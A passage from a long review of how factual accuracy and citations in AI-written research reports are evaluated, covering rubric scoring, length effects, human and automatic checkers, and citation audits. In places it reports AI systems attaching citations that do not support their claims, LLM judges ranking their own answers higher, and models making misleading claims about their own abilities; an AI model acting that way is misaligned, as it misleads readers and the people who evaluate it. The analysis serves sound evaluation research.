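| F1@K, with *K* = 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Completeness (four required points) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Every score except completeness improves, even though the reader has more to read and learns nothing more about the drug. Jiang and colleagues give bland claims less weight, but that might not help here, because the history of a word can be surprising.

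Padding doesn't lower completeness either, so discouraging it takes an explicit penalty, which some rubrics apply through criteria with negative weights. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes how to score these criteria in ResearchRubrics, where they can penalise misinformation and irrelevant topics. The evaluator adds up the weights of all the criteria that apply to the report, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of all the positive weights in the rubric. With a penalty of 0.2 for irrelevant material, the migraine answer would fall from 11% to (0.3 − 0.2) / 2.7, or about 4%. A further penalty of 1.0 for inventing a review would lower it to −33%.

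### Length, completeness and accuracy

Longer answers can cover more of the required points, but they also tend to contain a larger share of errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths and checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google Search. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of subjects such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

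These small declines add up over a long text. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains about 4.8 times as many correct claims as a 100-word one and 8.6 times as many false ones. Whether the additional correct claims justify the additional false ones depends on how the answer will be used. A person gathering leads for further research might accept the errors, but a patient who will act on the answer might not.

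The researchers tested three explanations for the decline in accuracy. The first was that early mistakes cause later ones, so they inserted errors into the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. The rest of the text was about as accurate (91.2%) as it was without the errors (90.8%). The second was that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, but new passages were equally accurate whatever its length. The results best fitted the third explanation, that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then less reliable ones. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. The researchers tested only one model from 2024, without search, and a model that can look up further facts may not run out of reliable ones so quickly.

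Rubrics can hide this problem because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI warns that long answers can raise HealthBench scores without being more useful or safe. The company ran several of its models at different length settings and estimated how much each extra character raised the score. It now subtracts that amount for each character over 2,000 and adds it for each character under 2,000. For every 500 characters, the adjustment is 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 3.92 on its harder version, HealthBench Hard.

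This can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores on HealthBench Hard from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which presents a medical model. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | About 4,100 | About 42 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 1,700 | About 39 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 2,800 | 38 | 32 |

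KMed-31B drops from first place to last. Its developers had not trained it to limit response length, so its lower score is partly due to long responses, which further training might shorten.

The adjustment is rough because it assumes that every model gains from extra length at the same rate as OpenAI's own models. It also takes points from a long answer whether the extra text is padding or a necessary warning. It can reward saying very little, since a 200-character reply would gain about 14 points on HealthBench Hard from the bonus alone. Anyone using adjusted scores should also look at the original scores and the answer lengths, which OpenAI publishes alongside them.

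Setting a maximum length is simpler. TREC's 400-word limit makes every system choose what to include. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) found that systems with the same average answer length still differed considerably in how many vital nuggets they included. A fixed limit works less well for research reports, because a sensible length depends on the task.

Another option is to score coverage and ease of reading separately, as *CompareDR* does. Claude Research scored 87 out of 100 there for meeting the task's requirements but only 45 for readability, which includes how efficiently a person can read the report. A combined score would have hidden that difference. Wu and colleagues judge readability by comparing whole reports in pairs, so a report can lose for being tedious even if every sentence is true and relevant.

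## How far can human and automatic checkers be trusted?

Every score in the earlier sections depends on verdicts from people or software. Both make mistakes, and errors in the gold labels can make an automatic checker look better or worse than it is.

### Experts working in their own fields

Huang and colleagues, who built DeepFact-Eval, measured how accurately specialists check research reports. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six questions in areas where they had published. Research agents wrote reports on these questions, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers then chose about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims that were important or likely to be wrong.

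About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The others were true claims with a narrow scope and a citation that clearly supported them. The students knew the set contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

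A person who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored at least 80%, because the tests had about four unsupported claims for every sound one. In the published set, 120 of the 143 test claims contain a planted error, and the students' score of 60.8% means 87 correct verdicts. They caught between 64 of the errors, if they recognised all 23 sound claims, and 87, if they recognised none. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors.

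Experts may mislabel fewer than 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, because only 27% of the claims were unsupported when the planted errors are excluded. For example, an expert who accepts 90% of sound claims and catches 55% of unsupported ones would score 62% on the hidden tests but 81% on the rest of the report. Most of that expert's mistakes would still be unsupported claims accepted as sound.

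### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a single round of expert labels is too unreliable to serve as a fixed standard. Their alternative, audit-then-score, lets checking agents challenge the labels:

1. Experts label the claims without help.
2. An agent judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the agent's case with the reasoning behind the current label, and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
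4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.
5. A stronger agent starts the next round.

Working unaided, the students labelled the hidden tests with 60.8% accuracy. They then audited three agents in turn, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. The paper describes four rounds because it includes the unaided one. The table shows the results of the first audit, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

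| Student alone | Agent | Student after the audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The students alone were right on 87 claims, the agent on 104, and the audited labels on 115. The students accepted most of the agent's good corrections, and the agent seldom misled them. But the audit fixed none of the 16 claims that the students and the agent had both got wrong, because the agent had nothing to dispute when it made the same mistake as the students. Later rounds could catch some of these mistakes only because the new agents found evidence that the first had missed.

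Some of the improvement may have come from the students looking at the same claims again in every round. But the three audits together took only about a third of the expert time, and the unaided round took the rest. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as high as if all of them had been audited.

### Why agreement doesn't show that annotators are right

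Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so the agreement rates that many studies report in support of their labels don't guarantee that the labels are correct. For example, two people who read only the summary of the migraine trial could both miss the age limit in the methods section and approve "adults of all ages".

Annotators may also agree because one defers to the other. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different speciality often adopted the first annotator's verdict. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. A person's agreement with their own earlier verdicts doesn't prove accuracy either. When the students rechecked ordinary claims about a month later, they repeated 92.7% of their verdicts, which shows only that their opinions were stable.

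Models can also agree with each other without being right. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 claims. Their agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but each model's agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. The models may have made the same mistakes, or some of the human labels may have been wrong, and the agreement figures alone don't show which.

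### Wrong and ambiguous gold labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Each item pairs a statement with a document that may or may not support it. Four language models judged every item, and the researchers kept those where a model disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges approved its reasoning. Two people then examined each of the 344 remaining items. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 items where the model was clearly wrong.

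One ambiguous item depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. A model with this information accepted the statement, but an annotator unfamiliar with the nickname could reasonably have rejected it. Other items depended on whether a rounded number counts as a match.

The wrong and ambiguous items together made up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that share to the original datasets, because they had already removed many unclear statements and balanced the labels. They also didn't inspect every item, so some bad labels probably remain.

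MiniCheck, a small checker, fell from second place to fifth, behind several larger language models, after the researchers corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous items. The correction method may have contributed to this, because the researchers considered correcting a label only when a language model's verdict differed from it, so labels could change only towards the models' verdicts. They left the four models that had flagged the items out of the ranking, but other language models may give similar verdicts.

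On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 84.6% against the original labels and an estimated 94.7% after experts reviewed the disagreements. Some of the original labels were poor. For example, the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" was labelled as supported, although the evidence covered only common variants of the gene and pointed to a higher risk from a rare one. But the experts reviewed only disagreements, so when DeepFact-Eval gave the same wrong answer as the original label, that answer still counted as correct.

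### Small models trained to check sources

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests how well software judges whether a source supports a claim. It combines seven datasets, balanced so that half the claims are supported. Even after training on about 13,000 examples, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of only about 80%, averaged over the two labels (supported and unsupported). GPT-4, without such training or step-by-step reasoning, tended to accept claims too readily. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, it accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims and rejected about one-sixth of the supported ones.

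Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds, the model had missed a detail, such as a number, or failed to make an inference that people make easily. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had received only an extract. Newer models should miss fewer details, but no model can find evidence that isn't in the extract it receives.

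*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a larger test and a family of small checkers. To create training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from the two combined. It then worked the sentences into a document. Removing one of them produced a document that no longer supported the claim. These examples teach a checker to combine information, which it must do to work out the migraine drug's advantage over placebo from two separate results.

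The best of these small models scored 74.7 and GPT-4 scored 75.3 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. But MiniCheck compares a claim with one document at a time, so it can reject a claim that two documents support only when read together.

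Small checkers are also less reliable on longer chains of reasoning. In the corrected data from Seo and colleagues, a larger version of MiniCheck scored 89.8 on SciFact, close to the 93.2 of OpenAI's o1. On CoverBench, which includes complex tables and financial data, it scored 59.3 against o1's 75.1. o1's instructions included nine worked examples. Adding these examples improved the scores of all but one of the language models, so it is an easy way to improve a judge.

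### Why the best checker depends on the dataset

Many checkers return a score, and the evaluator decides how high it must be for a claim to pass. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a checker's performance without requiring that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect checker has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

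Suppose a checker gives two supported claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported claims scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a supported claim with an unsupported one, and the supported claim scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* used this scale to compare eight automatic scorers. The table gives results for three of them on four datasets from AttributionBench and on HAGRID, which the researchers used as an additional check. The first scorer is a general entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another. BERTScore only compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context.

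| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. It was also the best on HAGRID, which also has long answers, so answer length alone can't explain the LFQA result. Evidence length might, since LFQA's source passages run to about 320 words and HAGRID's are short quotations, but doubling the model's input limit didn't help. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, scored 0.72 on LFQA, so not all entailment models fail there.

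BERTScore did well on LFQA, but it isn't good at checking details. On VitaminC, a set of short claims that often differ from their source in one edited detail, it scored only 0.60, while the entailment models scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The false placebo sentence in the migraine answer is this kind of claim, because it uses nearly the same words as the trial report.

The scorer with the best average on earlier datasets can do poorly on a new one. The researchers treated each of four AttributionBench datasets as new in turn and chose the scorer with the best average on the other three. On the new dataset, that scorer fell short of the best one by 0.17 on average. When LFQA was new, they chose the entailment model, which averaged about 0.76 on the other three datasets but scored 0.53 on LFQA, where BERTScore scored 0.91. When AttributedQA was new, they chose BERTScore, which scored 0.69 there,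 while the entailment model scored 0.90.

Using MiniCheck every time would have lost only 0.04 on average, but the researchers learned this only after testing it on all four. They recommend comparing the candidates on a human-labelled sample of the new data.

None of the eight scorers did well on ExpertQA, where the best reached 0.62. Problems with the labels may partly explain this. Of the 100 ExpertQA items that Seo and colleagues included, 14 proved ambiguous, and the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29 after the review.

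### Similar skill, different strictness

AUROC doesn't show what score a checker requires for a pass. On 208 labelled scientific claims, Goo and colleagues found three checkers with almost the same AUROC that behaved very differently at their usual settings. AttrScore is a small model trained to check citations, and DeBERTa-NLI is an entailment model.

| Checker | AUROC | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
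|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.88 | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.90 | 25% | 97% |

This difference in strictness explains most of the wide variation that Goo and colleagues found when they ran several checkers on the same citations. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. One checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged, so a reader who fixed only the citations flagged by one checker would miss many flagged by another.

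The choice of judge can affect an experiment's scores more than the change being tested. Amatya and colleagues tested five published methods for training models to be more factual. Changing either the LLM judge or the source of evidence moved the scores more than any of the methods did.

### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges avoid the worst failures of the cheaper scorers. On samples from the four AttributionBench datasets, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, it cost about 100 times as much as the cheaper scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

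Language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. A judge's bias is how much higher it ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average. If it puts its answer third and the others put it fourth on average, its bias is one place. A model that ranks its own answer highly is therefore not counted as biased if the others rank it just as highly.

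All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, even when those answers ranked among the weakest. The bias persisted without the grading criteria, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. The judges included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so recent models still have this problem. The study compares the judges only with one another, so it can't show whose ranking a physician would prefer.

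Detailed grading criteria don't prevent self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias grew with output length on two of the benchmarks and was stronger when the judge identified an output as its own. Using a judge from a different company than the system being tested is a sensible precaution. SmoothScore's judge, GPT-5, comes from the same company as the two systems it rated best, although human raters also rated one of them above Gemini Deep Research.

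The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using pairs of instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the instructions stay the same, so the researchers repeated each version and subtracted this inconsistency.

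Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task. Agreement fell most when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next worst task. It still fell most on that task when the five ratings were merged into two groups, so the finer scale explains only part of the drop. The test measures only consistency, so a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings would get a perfect score.

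Asking the same judge many times and taking the majority verdict doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges assessed ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. For several questions, the majority verdict changed with the prompt. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but evaluators can easily test their own judge by rewording the instructions once and counting the verdicts that change.

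### Limiting the errors that get through

Goo and colleagues accept that every checker makes mistakes and try to limit how many unsupported citations escape it. Their method, split conformal prediction, uses a set of *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported. The checker scores each one, with a higher score meaning that support seems more likely, and the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − *α* of unsupported citations, the evaluator takes the score in position

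*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

as the threshold, and sends every new citation with that score or a lower one to a person.

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among theirs, so the chance that it scores no higher than the 90th is at least 90%. This holds even for a weak checker, but a weak checker will also send many sound citations for review.

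The method reached its targets on new data of the same kind. At a target of 90%, it sent for review about 3% of the cited sentences from one research agent and 6% from another. But the labelled set paired answers with the wrong passage from the same paper, and these mismatches are fairly easy to recognise. At the same threshold, the method caught only 37% of the unsupported claims that people had labelled in SciFact, where the passage is usually closer to the claim.

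Using harder examples to set the threshold restores the 90% but requires more reviews. An evaluator who wants to catch overstatements like "adults of all ages" therefore needs labelled examples of overstatement, since examples of citations to the wrong passage would set the threshold too low.

### Which checker to use, and when to combine them

Small trained checkers work well for checking many short claims when the relevant passage has already been found. A large language model given worked examples is usually better for claims that need several steps of reasoning.

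A checker for claims in research reports needs to find and read whole documents. SAFE, which had matched hired annotators on biographies, was only 56% accurate on the claims that Huang and colleagues collected. About 59% of those claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been slightly more accurate. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims, while the general agent GPTResearcher accepted almost all of them but also many unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval was 83% accurate and cost about $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

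Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all fail on the same claims, the vote is still wrong on 20%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. It also cites evidence that a jury of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. A jury may therefore reduce self-preference but do little about a difficult passage that every model misreads.

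Another way to combine checkers is to have a cheap one handle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a stronger model or a person. For specialised claims, the best-supported arrangement is the one in the DeepFact study, where an expert judges a claim alone and then reviews an agent's evidence if the two disagree. But they can also agree on a wrong verdict. In the first audit, the student and the agent agreed on 80 test claims, and both were wrong on 16. Evaluators who send disputes to a second expert should therefore also send a random sample of the claims on which everyone agreed.

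## How often do current systems fail these checks?

Most large audits of citations use automatic checkers, so their percentages reflect the checkers' mistakes as well as the systems' mistakes. In a 2023 audit that used people instead, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences written by four search engines, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The products have changed a lot since then, but later audits still find many citations that fail these checks.

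### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, then extracted each citation and the sentences it covered, and fetched the cited page. Every pair of a sentence and a cited page went through three tests:

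1. **Link.** The page has to load. Dead links, paywalls and sites that block automated visitors all count as failures.
2. **Relevance.** An LLM judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same subject as the sentence.
3. **Support.** An LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain.

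The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
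| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of sentences passed the support test. A reader who clicked on a few links would usually find working, relevant pages and could easily conclude that the report was well sourced. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5.

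Onweller and colleagues also suggest, on thin evidence, that models make more mistakes when they cite more. They base this on OpenAI's models, which cited the most and scored only 39% to 59% for support. Two Claude models scored far above the others, but the remaining three scored between 52% and 59%, much like GPT-5.2.

The samples may be smaller than they appear. The paper gives a total of 130 questions, but every published success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, as would be expected if each model were tested on 30 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's scores are based on five reports.

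### Does more searching make citations worse?

The study's second experiment varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make. The table shows the percentage of sentences that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 46 | 43 | 38 | 36 | 37 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 74 | 69 | 61 | 62 | 59 | 58 |

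The score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, where a model with more sources to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but some scoring rules could also lower the score as reports draw on more sources.

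Under one such rule, the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a model writes three sentences, saying that the migraine drug was approved in 2019, that the trial included 240 adults and that the trial lasted 12 weeks, and cites source 1 only after the third. The program would check all three sentences against source 1, and the sentence about approval would fail. The score would be two out of three, although the citation may apply only to the sentences about the trial. If more searching leads to longer passages with fewer citations per sentence, the score will fall even if the model reports its sources just as accurately.

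The program also judges each source separately, so it can reject a sentence that is supported only by two sources combined. A model that has read 40 pages has more chances to write such sentences than one that has read two.

A citation also counts as a failure when the evidence for it is missing from the copy of the page the judge sees. If a model cites a figure from a table deep in a long document and the fetched copy lacks that table, the judge will reject the citation even though it is correct. A model may cite such details after 100 searches, whereas after two it may write general statements that almost any page on the subject would confirm.

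The judge also adds some uncertainty. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Even if they had agreed with 90 out of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. A sample of that size would also contain too few verdicts at each search depth to show whether the judge becomes stricter or less accurate as reports get more complicated.

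Onweller and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for the second experiment, but the percentages are consistent with small samples. At 50 tool calls, for example, 98.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's links worked and 61.2% of its sentences passed, which matches 48 and 30 out of 49. Multiples of 49 would also fit. If there were about 50 pairs at each depth, chance could move a score by roughly 14 points in either direction, so part of Claude's decline might be noise. GPT-5.4's 62-point decline is too large to be explained by chance, but about 53 of those points come from two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150. Its score changes little between 10 and 100 calls.

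The SmoothScore study, however, found little or no tendency for reports that cite more documents to overstate their conclusions more. The decline is a good reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of quality, but it doesn't establish that searching causes errors. Rescoring the same reports using only their cited sentences would show how much of the decline comes from the program's rule for uncited sentences.

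### Medical questions and research reports

Failure rates depend on whether statements or whole answers are counted. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and used SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for medical answers, to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, while nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Doctors who independently assessed a sample reached similar conclusions. All seven models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current products perform.

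*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited deep research agents and search engines that write answers. It splits each answer into statements and builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first table marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the second marks which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of marks in the first table that also appear in the second. In the migraine answer, the first table would have five marks and only the one for the trial's length would also appear in the second, so citation accuracy would be 20%.

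Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems in the audit. The second table also shows statements that no listed source supports. This is a more serious fault than citing the wrong source from a good list, because the reader can't find the evidence by trying the other links. Venkit and colleagues found that a large fraction of statements had this fault. Systems in deep research mode were less overconfident than ordinary search products, but they still gave one-sided answers to questions on which people disagree.

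Some audits give higher figures. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) sets 100 PhD-level research tasks and checks whether the page at each cited address supports the claim. Its citation accuracy scores ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. *DeepResearch Bench* also counts "effective citations", the average number of supported citations per report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the most, about 111, even though its accuracy was well below that of Perplexity's agent. A system can therefore produce both more supported citations and more unsupported ones than its rivals.

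Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from *DeepResearch Bench*, yet the newer models they tested scored only 39% to 77%. Models are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. The later study's stricter rules probably explain much of the gap, although it also used different agents and added questions from another test.

A third set of tasks, DRACO, is based on real requests to Perplexity. It has 100 tasks in ten subject areas and grades reports against lists of criteria. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, citation quality and factual accuracy were the weakest parts of the reports. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These are scores against the criteria, so 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the citations were wrong.

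None of these audits checks everything a careful reader would. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation and then to the passage in the source, and also checks whether the source is reliable. A report could do well in any of these audits by quoting unreliable sources accurately.

### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025) is the largest audit of AI answers about news, and follows an earlier study by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

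The Association for International Broadcasting's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Those two shares add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both.

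Gemini raises the average considerably. 76% of its answers had significant issues, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular assistant.

Whether an answer has a "significant issue" is also a matter of editorial judgment. A journalist may object to missing context or to an opinion presented as fact, which an automatic citation check might not catch. The study is therefore broader than the others and harder to reproduce. The EBU reports some improvement since the BBC's first study, but warns that the results from many broadcasters can't be compared directly with the BBC's earlier ones. All the answers came from 2025 versions of the assistants.

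### Factual accuracy

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests four ways an answer can be inaccurate and averages the results. When it appeared in December, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%.

| Part of the suite | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Answer questions with a search tool | 83.8% |
| Parametric | Answer factual questions from memory | 76.4% |
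| Grounding | Write a long answer based only on a supplied document | 69.0% |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about images | 46.1% |

The model did worse with the document in front of it than from memory, but the grounding test is harder to pass. A short answer from memory needs only one fact to be right, while a long answer fails the grounding test if any part of it lacks support in the document or if it doesn't deal with the request. The search and image scores differ by almost 38 points, so someone who only wants to ask questions about text will learn more from the separate scores than from the overall average.

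More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that models must answer without searching. When it was released in late 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score (right minus wrong answers) of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on its results page with 33, and then GPT-6 Astra with 44. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

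The real improvement may be larger, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis says this is why most models score lower on the new version. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the old questions correctly with a net score of 43, which implies that it got about 24% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the new questions wrong.

Part of the question set is public, so developers could have trained on it, but there is little sign that this has distorted the results. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the models' rankings on the two sets were almost identical.

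### What developers report about recent models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results on AA-Omniscience. The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The earlier generation already tended to answer rather than decline. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one.

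The card gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale that Artificial Analysis uses, where Fable 5.1 scored 43. Several differences in the set-up could explain the gap. Anthropic used only the public questions, and it tested the version without Fable's safeguards, which pass some requests on biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, it scored 44, one point more than Fable 5.1. Comparing that 44 with Anthropic's 57 would make Anthropic's model look 13 points ahead.

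OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates will be much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations with reported errors. This selection may also exaggerate Astra's improvement. If some of the reported errors were Sol's own, even an equally unreliable model would probably repeat fewer of them than Sol.

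OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for Sol. These figures probably measure how often each model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, rather than how often it makes factual errors. The announcement lists the benchmark with the alignment results and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. It also says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make them, which matches the two percentages.

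The figure was also unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that archived launch-day copies of the announcement first showed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%. Both figures later returned to their original values. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the set-up. A change of that size is small for a score near 50%, but here it roughly halved Astra's rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't calculate how much variation to expect.

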